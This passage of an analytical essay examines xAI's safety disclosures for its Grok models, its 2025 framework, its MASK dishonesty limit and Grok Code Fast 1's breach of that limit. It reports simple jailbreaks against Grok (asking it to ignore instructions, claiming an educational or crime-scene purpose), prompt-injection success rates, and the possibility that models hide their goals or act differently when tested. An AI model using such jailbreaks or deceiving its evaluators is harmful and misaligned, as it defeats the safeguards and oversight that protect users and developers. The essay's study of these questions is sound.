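Between them, OpenAI and Google published two cards late and decided that a third was unnecessary. xAI never published a card for a flagship model and did not say why. This matters because outsiders can dispute a stated reason, as they did with OpenAI's and Google's, and can sometimes hold the company to it. Google, for example, had called its release experimental, so continuing to withhold a card became awkward as the model became a normal product.

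None of the reasons OpenAI and Google gave for delaying or skipping system cards would have applied to Grok 3 for long. OpenAI justified waiting with deep research by saying that few people could use it, but xAI made Grok 3 free to everyone after three days. Google's excuse that its release was experimental is the closest to xAI's beta label, but Google used it for only 22 days. By that standard, xAI would have had to publish a card by 11 March. OpenAI's reason for skipping a card for GPT-4.1 did not fit a flagship model.

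Twenty days after their respective launches, xAI and Google each had a flagship model in use and no system card. Critics who were surprised by xAI's behaviour in February should have been nearly as surprised by Google's in early April. The two companies differed much only once Google published something and xAI did not.

By July, researchers at rival companies were making this comparison. Samuel Marks of Anthropic acknowledged that his own company, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their releases, but wrote that they at least made some effort to test safety before release and document the findings, while xAI did not. TechCrunch quoted him in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*, a story about Grok 4. Marks went too far if Dan Hendrycks was right that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His point about documentation was correct,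 and it applied equally to Grok 3.

In its February update, OpenAI also promised a revised safety framework "later this year". It published one in mid-April, less than ten weeks later and a few weeks before xAI's update was due. Competition therefore did not prevent OpenAI from updating its framework that spring. This does not show that xAI could have done the work as quickly, because OpenAI had a much larger safety team and had set itself an easier deadline.

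### What the rivals' lapses show

The three lapses by OpenAI and Google are some evidence that competition was putting pressure on everyone. All of them came after R1, which fits the DeepSeek explanation. But OpenAI had also been late long before R1. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the system card that August, nearly three months later, which was a longer delay than for either deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One earlier case doesn't prove that R1 made no difference, but it shows that a leading company could release a major model without a card before DeepSeek was a serious concern.

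Neither OpenAI nor Google gave competition as its reason. The best written evidence that it mattered is a clause in OpenAI's revised framework, which Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", which means a competitor's carelessness could become a reason for OpenAI to do less. The clause doesn't mention system cards, so it can't explain the missing card for GPT-4.1. It does make it more believable that staff at other companies, including xAI, also watched what their rivals omitted without penalty.

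Weak enforcement could also explain the lapses, and more simply. No regulator could penalise a company for a late card in 2025, and people often miss deadlines that nobody enforces, even when they are not competing with anyone. Competition gives a company a reason to skip the work, and weak enforcement lets it do so with little consequence, so either would produce the same late cards. Separating the two explanations would require a company that faced little competition and had no legal duty to publish, and no major AI developer was in that position.

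The comparison also depends on a small and uneven sample. Journalists wrote about these releases because something was missing, so the table above makes OpenAI and Google look less reliable than a full list of their models would. Meta is a fairer comparison because it was also trying to catch up, while OpenAI and Google were ahead of xAI. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that April, though a thin one.

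Even so, competition alone would probably have made xAI's delay only somewhat longer than its rivals', perhaps by several weeks because its team was small. It explains much less well why xAI never published a card, when OpenAI and Google had each published one for a flagship model within about three weeks of the releases that critics complained about.

xAI had planned an even earlier release before R1 appeared, which counts against DeepSeek as the reason for the launch date. Rivalry more broadly could still explain the date, since xAI had been trying to overtake OpenAI from the start. The comparison with other companies makes competition, whether from China or the United States, a plausible reason for a delay, but it leaves most of xAI's silence unexplained.

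### The evidence that would settle it

xAI's internal documents could settle much of this, though none of the relevant ones seem to be public. The most useful would be the list of tasks that staff had to finish before they could release Grok 3. If a system card was never on the list, competition in February did not remove it, and the cause probably lay in how xAI usually worked. If someone had started a card and a manager cancelled it, the date and the reason would matter a great deal. A message from late January about R1 would support the DeepSeek explanation, while one from mid-February about GPT-4.5 would support the rivalry explanation.

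Launch schedules from before and after 20 January would show whether R1's release changed xAI's plans, or at least stopped the launch from slipping further. Test records would show whether xAI had safety results it chose not to publish.

The important evidence about the framework dates from February to August 2025. Drafts and emails could show who was responsible for the update, how much time they had for it and whether xAI reassigned them to Grok 4. Records of requests for more safety staff would also help. If managers rejected those requests so that they could hire more people to train models, both competition and xAI's own priorities contributed to the missed deadline.

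Some of this could still come out in court. Devin Kim, who is suing over his dismissal, already worked at xAI when it launched Grok 3, and American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. But his case is mainly about events in September 2025, so the judge may not require xAI to hand over documents from February, and a settlement could keep any documents private.

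## How xAI documented its models before DeepSeek-R1

xAI documented its earlier models no better than Grok 3, which suggests that pressure from DeepSeek-R1 was not the reason it left out a system card for Grok 3. Between November 2023 and January 2025, xAI announced three main language models and added two image generators to its chatbot, and its launch posts contain no safety results for any of them. The closest it came was a very short "model card" for its first model, Grok 1.

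### Grok 1 and its model card

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, introduced Grok 1 as an early beta and "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Only a limited number of people in the United States could try it at first. It scored 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The model card xAI issued with it is a table of five short rows covering the model's design, intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation. xAI warned that Grok could make things up and that people should check its work. In the last row, xAI said early testers had done some "adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It did not say what they tried, how often they succeeded or whether xAI changed anything as a result.

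xAI released a model card in 2023, so writers who call the Grok 4 card of August 2025 its first are mistaken, though the later card was the first to report safety test results. *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful requests and how easily attackers could hijack it. The 2023 card has no figures of this kind. It is closer to the short sheets that researchers had proposed in 2018, though even those were supposed to include test results.

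In its 2023 announcement, xAI listed scalable oversight and adversarial robustness among its research interests. It named the same two 15 months later in the only sentence on safety in its Grok 3 post. xAI also wrote in 2023 that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but it described no such safeguards in its posts on Grok 1.5 and Grok 2.

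### The release of Grok 1's weights

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (17 March 2024) made the model's weights free to download, modify and use commercially. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) called Grok-1, with its 314 billion parameters, the largest language model yet made public.

xAI released the raw base model, without the later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The adversarial testing in the model card was presumably on the chatbot version, so it would have revealed little about this one. A company also can't take weights back once people have copied them. xAI did not discuss any of this in its post.

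The danger from releasing Grok 1's weights was probably small, and xAI could have made the case for the release in a paragraph. Grok 1 was much weaker than GPT-4, and Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that running it would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. The release also let outside researchers test the model however they liked, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not allow with their best models.

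### Grok 1.5

About two weeks later, xAI announced Grok 1.5 with no model card and no mention of safety. The announcement covers benchmark scores, the software xAI used for training, and a context window of 128,000 tokens, 16 times the previous length. Grok 1.5 beat the original GPT-4 at programming but scored below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on all four tests xAI reported. The Decoder concluded that xAI still lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

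xAI had not yet promised anyone a safety report. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which makes Grok 2 a better test of its habits.

### Grok 2

xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), dated 13 August, claimed "frontier capabilities" and said the model put the company "at the forefront of AI development". xAI had also called Grok 1 a "frontier" model, so the word alone doesn't prove much. This time the scores were better. Grok 2 beat GPT-4o on four of the eight tests in xAI's table and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. It reached third place on Chatbot Arena, level with GPT-4o, according to Ramirez-Camara, in *xAI is beta-testing two new models*.

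xAI described its internal testing in a few sentences. Staff it called AI tutors compared pairs of answers from Grok and chose the better one, judging mainly how well the model followed instructions and whether its facts were right. xAI did not mention testing for dangerous abilities or harmful requests. The only security measures in the post were for customers' accounts, such as a second login step for companies using the API.

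xAI's safety framework was not due for another six months, but the best practices it had affirmed in Seoul had no grace period. In AGORA's copy, these include having insiders and outsiders attack frontier models to look for "severe and novel threats", and reporting a model's limitations publicly. xAI may have done the first in private. It did very little of the second for Grok 2.

OpenAI published its late system card for GPT-4o in the same month that Grok 2 came out, which shows that a leading company thought a model of about Grok 2's ability needed one.

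### The image generators

Grok 2 could also make pictures, using FLUX.1, a model from the start-up Black Forest Labs. Paying X subscribers soon posted many images that other companies' tools would have refused to make. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported pictures of Donald Trump flying a plane into the World Trade Center and of the prophet Muhammad holding a bomb. The newspaper wrote that the tool lacked most of the industry's standard safeguards.

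Grok's image generator did have some limits. A reporter for Fortune (2024) asked several times for a nude image of Taylor Swift and got a clothed one each time. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) noted that Business Insider could not get pictures of certain crimes, such as robbing a bank. But one user found that Grok would produce violent images if he said they were for "medical or crime scene analysis".

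xAI had not published its content rules in detail, as GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* pointed out, so people had to work them out by trial and error. This is a useful caution about the language models too. xAI had safeguards here that it did not document, and it may have had others. Musk's public reply to the complaints was that Grok was "the most fun AI in the world!"

The Seoul signatories had also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated images. OpenAI added a watermark to its images but Grok did not, according to a Verge article quoted by Nieman Lab (2024). xAI could argue that the commitments cover only general-purpose models and therefore exclude image generators, although it had built this generator into its main chatbot.

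In December 2024 xAI replaced FLUX.1 with its own model, Aurora. Users found it in Grok's menu on Saturday 7 December, but it had disappeared by Sunday afternoon. Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* (2024) suggested that it might have been released too early. xAI officially announced Aurora on Monday. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) praised its "realistic portraits of humans" and did not mention safeguards or testing. xAI also compared Aurora's pictures with those of rival tools, and The Decoder (2024) noticed that Google's and OpenAI's tools had refused to draw Musk in one comparison. xAI evidently saw their refusal as a selling point for Aurora.

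### Advisers and staff

xAI had a well-known safety adviser from the start. Dan Hendrycks had warned in his newsletter that a new company under Musk would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. He then emailed Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, to ask about its plans, and this led to the job, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. He said Musk had agreed in their first meeting that "we should not try to win the extinction race".

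Hendrycks was well qualified to help xAI test its models, as the lead author of MMLU, one of the benchmarks xAI used for Grok 1. But he was an outside adviser who also ran a non-profit. He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, a data company, in November 2024, for $12 a year. He could recommend a safety report, but there is no sign that he could require one. Beltran (2023) listed Musk as xAI's only director.

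There is less evidence of safety expertise among the staff. *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety?* found only one member of the founding team, Tony Wu, among the published signatories of a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is weak evidence about what the others believed, because the published list left out some less famous signatories.

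By October 2024 xAI was advertising for an *AI Safety Engineer* at $180,000 to $440,000 a year, so it was clearly willing to pay for safety work while it trained Grok 3. A copy of the advertisement from November lists finding safety shortcomings in Grok among the duties. xAI also told applicants that its team was small and that it encouraged engineers to work across several areas, so a safety engineer might not have spent all their time on safety. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the number of safety staff in 2024, but The Washington Post later counted two or three for most of 2025, which suggests that the recruitment did little to enlarge the safety staff.

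### What Musk said about safety

In July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that a superintelligent AI of this kind would want to keep humanity around because people are more interesting than empty planets (Fortune, 2023).

This plan is not convincing. Scientists find mice interesting but still sometimes harm them in experiments. Developers also have no reliable way to make a model curious or honest. Even if the theory is right about what a superintelligence would choose to do, it does not address people misusing a chatbot, since a perfectly truthful model would give a poisoner a correct recipe.

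The theory that truthfulness makes a model safe might have made xAI less interested in refusals, and it fits the 2023 promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions". But it does not justify skipping safety reports, because a company that holds this theory should want to measure truthfulness and publish the results. xAI said its tutors had judged Grok 2 on factual accuracy but gave no figures.

Musk's support for regulation is stronger evidence in xAI's favour. On 26 August 2024, two weeks after the launch of Grok 2, he wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a safety bill that Hendrycks had played a large part in drafting. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to test them for safety and be able to shut them down, according to Quartz. Companies would also have had to report security incidents and protect whistleblowers. Hetzner (2024)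 pointed out in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the bill would probably affect Musk's own company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Musk was asking the state to make companies do safety work that xAI had just shown no public evidence of doing. That looks hypocritical, but someone who thought safety work was important and feared falling behind by doing it alone might do the same. Hendrycks called competitive pressures "the largest risk factor", and a law would have slowed everyone. Musk's support for the bill fits the rivalry explanation quite well. It counts against the harshest form of the company explanation, that he did not care about safety, but not against the milder form, that he cared but gave the work few people and little time.

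### Was xAI too small to need safety reports?

A defender could say that xAI's early silence was reasonable because the company was young and had few staff, and its models were weaker than others already on the market. In 2023, GPT-4 would have been more useful than Grok 1 to someone who wanted help with a biological weapon. This is a good argument for the first two models. If it explains the silence, we would also expect xAI to publish more as its models caught up.

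The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below the best of the rivals xAI chose for comparison. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Announced | Behind on MMLU | Behind on MATH | Safety information at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | 13.4 | 18.6 | A mention of adversarial testing |
| Grok 1.5 | March 2024 | 5.5 | 10.4 | None |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 1.2 | 0.5 | None |

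xAI almost closed the gap in nine months, and over the same period went from saying very little about safety to saying nothing. The scores exaggerate the progress somewhat, because the best models were all approaching the maximum on MMLU. Even so, the models' weakness can't be the main reason for the silence, at least by Grok 2.

Lack of staff is a better excuse, but it also became weaker because xAI had billions of dollars to hire with by the end of 2024. The Grok 1 model card shows that the company could produce at least a short document when it was only a few months old. The Future of Life Institute had given xAI a D- by December 2024, so the company's poor reputation on safety also came before R1.

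This history is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek explanation, which implies that xAI documented its models better before January 2025. It fits both of the other explanations. Musk had said in 2023 that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, so xAI had a rival to catch up with every time it released a model. The image generators slightly favour the company explanation, because xAI chose looser safeguards than its rivals and advertised the difference, which a lack of time to write about safeguards would not explain.

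After Grok 3, xAI could no longer make even a weak case that its models didn't matter because a malicious user would be better off with another company's model. Without extended reasoning, Grok 3 solved 52% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 39% for the best rival of the same type, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. xAI had also published a draft safety framework, and the deadline it had accepted in Seoul had just passed.

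Outsiders therefore had much more reason to expect a system card in February 2025 than in August 2024. But xAI launched Grok 3 much as it had launched Grok 2, with a beta label, a high ranking on Chatbot Arena and a table of benchmark scores.

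## Grok 4 and the August 2025 framework

xAI released its next flagship model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025, again without a system card. It published one six weeks later, on the same day as the overdue safety framework. In the framework, xAI set two limits that a model had to meet before release. Within about a week, it released a coding model that failed one of them.

### The launch and the protests

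xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), is almost entirely about the model's capabilities. xAI called Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world" and said it had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does on practice problems. Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The post lists security and data-protection certificates for business customers but no safety tests. It also omits xAI's draft framework, which the company had mentioned with Grok 3.

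xAI also gave up its best excuse. It sold Grok 4 to subscribers and software developers from the first day and did not call it a beta.

The day before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix the problem, but he and his team did not mention the posts in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). They promised a coding model for August.

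Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, quotes him calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak complained that the system card was missing, that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He thought even DeepSeek-R1 did better, since it "at least sometimes requires jailbreak".

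An anonymous tester reached a similar conclusion in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. The tester needed nothing more elaborate than asking Grok to ignore extraneous instructions and weakly claiming an educational purpose. This was one person's informal test, and it did not cover malicious code or advanced biological weapons.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release of Grok 4 "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, "whether they were done properly", and whether the results warranted more safeguards. A system card would have shown at least which tests were run. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, a behavior xAI had not documented.

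xAI responded to the complaints about the model's behaviour. It explained that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the system prompt to stop both and published the changes.

xAI did not respond to the complaints about documentation. Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be published, and got no answer. Hendrycks said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

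### What xAI disclosed in August

xAI's 20 August model card contains much of what the critics had asked for. xAI tested Grok 4 with thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, and the model answered almost none of them. When testers added jailbreaks, it answered at most 1%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out multi-step malicious tasks, its answer rate was 14%.

These results are for the versions "now available to our customers", whose system prompts included a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. They don't show how Grok 4 behaved at launch. AI Lab Watch also found that, shortly after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. xAI had blocked this by the following week.

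xAI's choice of test questions may explain the contradiction. It wrote that the requests showed "clear intent" to commit a crime, so a model could score close to zero and still answer someone who asks for the same instructions without giving a reason. Three months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company admitted to a separate error. It had said it tested refusals in six languages, but the published results covered only English.

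The August card also contains the closest thing to an official safety finding on Grok 3. xAI wrote that "previous generations of Grok" had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and that attackers could hijack them with hidden instructions. It did not name Grok 3 or say when it discovered this. If xAI knew by February 2025, users should have been able to read about it in a system card.

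xAI reported strong results on dangerous knowledge. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology test, nearly three times the average for expert virologists and four times the example limit in xAI's draft. It was also above the example limits for the other biology and hacking tests on which the card gives a score. The comparison is imperfect because xAI may have meant the draft's limits to apply with safeguards on. But xAI itself called Grok 4's biology capabilities "expert-level" and the area of highest concern, and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

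According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. For at least part of that summer, then, xAI was selling access to a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses and few safeguards against misuse, which makes the six-week delay more serious.

### The missing evaluator

The card originally contained a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to that paragraph, which AI Lab Watch preserved, the institute tested Grok 4 without its safeguards and found "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, which it considered similar to the risk from other leading models. It also found Grok 4 about as good at hacking as its rivals but not yet as good as a human professional.

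xAI removed the paragraph on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and the card still says it was last updated on 20 August. xAI kept the reassuring result about hacking but now credits it to unnamed "third-party testing". AI Lab Watch's Zach Stein-Perlman found this somewhat suspicious, though he did not know what had happened. The institute may simply have objected to xAI publishing its findings.

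The deleted paragraph is evidence in xAI's favor in one respect: it suggests that qualified outsiders had tested Grok 4 in some depth, which would fit Hendrycks's claim in July. But xAI did not say whether the institute tested the model before or after the launch, so the paragraph doesn't show that the results influenced the release.

### The framework compared with the draft

In its August 2025 framework, xAI set rules for publicly available models for the first time. It also removed most of the numbers and weakened several of the promises in the earlier draft.

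| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models "not currently in development" | xAI's models in general, including current ones |
| Dangerous knowledge | Example limits on six tests | Five of the same tests, with no limits |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 |
| Lying | Example limit of under 50% on MASK | Under 1 in 2 on MASK, now adopted |
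| Attitudes to power, spreading similar AIs and correction | Four example limits | No tests or limits |
| Effect of a bad score | Safeguards are "adequate only if" scores are within the limits | Safeguards "may depend" on scores |
| Imminent catastrophe | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |
| Attacks on safeguards by outside testers | xAI "will" arrange them | No such promise |
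| Next version | Within three months | No date |

The wider scope is an improvement. It may also explain the weaker wording, since it is easy to write "would" about models that don't exist yet, and a company's lawyers are likely to be more careful once the rules apply to a product. But the weaker wording matters most in the passage on emergencies, where xAI's promise to shut down a system that made a catastrophe more likely became something it "may" do.

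There is a good case for replacing limits on biological knowledge with a limit on answers, because the new limit measures the safeguards directly. xAI also gave more detail about what it wanted to block. It listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, including evading controls on restricted supplies and acquiring listed pathogens, and said it had identified them with outside experts such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

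However, outsiders would find it hard to check the new limit because its questions come from an internal benchmark, unlike those in the draft. xAI also did not say whether the limit applies when users try jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch argued that a low average provides little reassurance either way, because someone who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time.

xAI did not report a score on this limit in the Grok 4 card or in the two cards that followed. In November it reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, which is within the limit. When testers tried to trick the filter, the figures rose to 20% and 12%. The model itself may have refused some of the questions that got through, so even these numbers don't settle whether Grok 4.1 met the limit under attack.

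xAI has no limit for hacking. It wrote that it relied on its basic refusal policy because independent assessments showed its models were still weaker than human professionals. That may have been correct in August 2025, but xAI did not say what result would show it was no longer true.

AI Lab Watch was also unconvinced by the passage on security. In February xAI had said it intended to protect its models against theft by "a motivated non-state actor", such as a criminal group. In August it said, without giving evidence, that this protection was in place. The following week Musk said that an engineer had downloaded xAI's entire code repository. Stein-Perlman argued that a company this vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to outsiders who bribe or threaten them.

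Stelling and colleagues gave the August framework 16% overall, which tied xAI with Nvidia for eighth place among the twelve companies they scored. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and 21% for analysing them, both above the median. Its analysis score matched those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it scored 5% for risk treatment, which covers what a company will do to keep risks acceptable. That was the lowest score of the twelve, and the median was 21%.

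This matches the framework's text, in which xAI describes in some detail how someone might develop a biological weapon but says little about what would make it hold back a model. On another point, Stelling and colleagues were slightly unfair. They wrote that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card despite committing to share its test results, but in the draft xAI had said only that it "may publish" them.

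### What MASK measures

The only limit xAI set for loss of control is on lying. It relies on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. In one, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and it counts as lying if it promises a visitor woolly mammoths but tells the testers that there are none.

Evasive answers, such as changing the subject, do not count as lies. False answers do not count either if the model shows no consistent belief about the matter. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49% passes, but it may therefore have given a direct, honest answer far less than 51% of the time.

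Stein-Perlman mainly objects that MASK tests for the wrong kind of lie. The model says there are mammoths because its instructions push it to sell tickets, so the test measures whether it puts being helpful ahead of being honest. People worried about loss of control fear a model that hides its own goals. Such a model would have good reason to tell the truth about mammoths, because a good score would help get it released. MASK can't distinguish it from a model that is always honest.

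xAI acknowledged part of this problem. In the framework, xAI wrote that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, and that realistic tests are hard to build. It nevertheless made MASK the deciding test for release.

Stein-Perlman also thought a limit of 50% was far too high, and that a low score would mean less once a company had trained its models to achieve one. xAI did train its models against lying. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge bad behaviour during training and reduce the reward for it. By then, xAI was using a modified version of MASK, so its later scores may not be comparable with those from 2025.

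He preferred methods that don't depend on a single pre-release score. Google DeepMind planned to use "control", which means limiting and monitoring what a model can do in case it is untrustworthy. Anthropic relied more on audits, in which researchers look for hidden goals. Both methods take much more work than running MASK, and neither would produce a simple pass mark that outsiders could check.

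MASK is still useful for other purposes. For example, a business that uses Grok to answer customers would want to know how readily the model lies on the business's behalf. But a limit on the MASK score is a weak safeguard against loss of control, and xAI had difficulty meeting even that limit.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI kept its promise of a coding model for August. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI had adopted the 50% limit six days earlier. It had run the test on the final version of the model, so it cannot say that the result came from an unfinished one.

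xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It said the high rate might be partly due to safety training, which had taught the model to answer everything that did not clearly involve a prohibited activity. It then argued that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk to be low because Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge.

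The argument about capability is reasonable. Stein-Perlman himself thinks current models pose very little risk of loss of control because they lack the necessary abilities. If xAI's framework had applied the limit only to models above a certain capability level, Grok Code Fast 1 might well have been exempt.

The argument about coding is weaker, and the card partly contradicts it. xAI wrote in the card that it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model for general conversation. Gallagher points out that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with agents, which act on their own, than with chatbots. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, and a user who can't check every step has to trust its account of what it did. In xAI's favour, it ran MASK on the model without the software that coding agents normally work in, so the score may not show how often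 the model would lie in ordinary use.

The wording of the limit supports neither argument. xAI wrote that its criterion for "system deployment" was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", with no exception for a model's purpose or ability. A defender could point to a later passage, where xAI says it will "balance various factors" in its decisions and that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh a bad result.

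That passage is broad enough to cover almost anything, but xAI did not invoke it. In the card, xAI argued that the risk was low and did not weigh it against any benefit. The passage's example also concerns a model given to "certain trusted parties", while Grok Code Fast 1 was available through xAI's API and other companies' products. On an ordinary reading, xAI broke its own rule. If the passage does excuse the release, xAI could have released any model it wanted to sell, despite the limit.

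The Information reported the violation around the end of September, after AI Lab Watch pointed it out. Stein-Perlman told The Information it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The criticism is fair in that xAI never told readers the model had failed, but the company did publish the score in a table. Without that number, nobody outside xAI would have noticed the violation so quickly.

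The MASK result also drew attention away from a worse result on AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it works with. Attackers succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. This is probably the more practical danger for a model that reads other people's code and can run commands, and xAI had set no limit on it.

### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

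xAI released two more models that autumn and published a card for each. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, can either reason before it answers or reply at once, and xAI tested both modes. It did the same with Grok 4.1.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August | 43% | Not reported |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August | 71.9% | Not reported |
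| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September | 47% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November | 49% | 46% |

Grok 4 Fast was therefore over the limit whenever customers turned reasoning off. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) called this increase interesting and advised developers who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on, but did not mention the limit. A limit on deployment should cover every version that customers can use, and xAI was selling both modes. xAI could argue that the model passed in its main mode, since the framework does not specify which one counts. Gallagher's account of xAI's violations does not mention this case.

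xAI also tried adding a short instruction telling Grok 4 Fast to answer truthfully. The dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without it. This shows how much a MASK score can depend on a few lines of text. The 43% for Grok 4 already included the benefit of an instruction to be honest.

The released version of Grok 4 Fast did not have the instruction against deception. xAI said so in the model card's results, but earlier in the card it said it used this safeguard. A month before, it had also written in its framework that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive" through the system prompt. The inconsistency may have been a drafting mistake, but readers can't tell which safeguards a model has if the company's documents contradict each other.

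Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both modes. Even if the 1,000 questions were a perfect random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, chance alone could move a score of 49% by about three percentage points either way, so the result is hardly distinguishable from a fail. It was also worse than Grok 4's, although xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had reduced its lying.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, also rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. In its August framework, xAI had said that sycophancy might make loss of control more likely but had set no limit for it.

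### What this says about the three explanations

Events in these months do little to support the DeepSeek explanation. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card almost half a year after R1, and the rival it singled out in its announcement was Claude Opus 4. A footnote in the August framework cites DeepSeek's R1 paper, but as evidence of how well distillation works, which has no bearing on whether to publish safety results.

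Rivalry better explains the coding model. Musk's team had promised it for August before a large audience, and holding it back for more training would have left the market to competitors for longer. Other companies also applied their rules loosely when they had a model ready. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework clearly required, and argued that the wording was ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode that month and at first relied on safety tests of an older model.

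But competition did not force xAI to break its rule in order to release the coding model on time. xAI was finishing the framework in the same weeks as the model and could have added a sentence exempting less capable models or coding tools. It might also have lowered the score with an instruction like the one it tried on Grok 4 Fast, though that may not have been enough. Either step would have taken very little time. xAI did neither, which suggests that the people who decided on releases did not treat the framework as binding, or that nobody had the job of comparing the two documents. Both possibilities support the company explanation, and the second is consistent with a safety team of two or three people.

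The August card also shows how quickly such a small team could work, since xAI published it 42 days after launching Grok 4. At the same pace, a card for Grok 3 would have been ready by 31 March 2025, ten days before xAI began selling the model to developers. The comparison is rough because xAI may have started work on the Grok 4 card before the launch and may have had more help by the summer. But even at half that pace, it would have finished a Grok 3 card in mid-May, about eight weeks before Grok 4 came out.

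## xAI's safety documents once the law required them

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety results with each new frontier model. xAI had done neither properly in early 2025, when both were voluntary. It now publishes model cards regularly, though not always on time. In June 2026, it removed the only two numerical limits in its framework.

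### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. xAI has not published how much computing it used to train its models, but it evidently accepts that the law applies to it, since it wrote in December 2025 that its framework complied.

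Such a company must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside testers and reviews its safeguards before a release. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company must also publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card counts if it contains this information. Deployment means making a model available to others for use, with an exception for testing and development but none for betas. If the law had been in force in February 2025 and Grok 3 was large enough to be covered, xAI would have had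 to publish results by the day of the launch.

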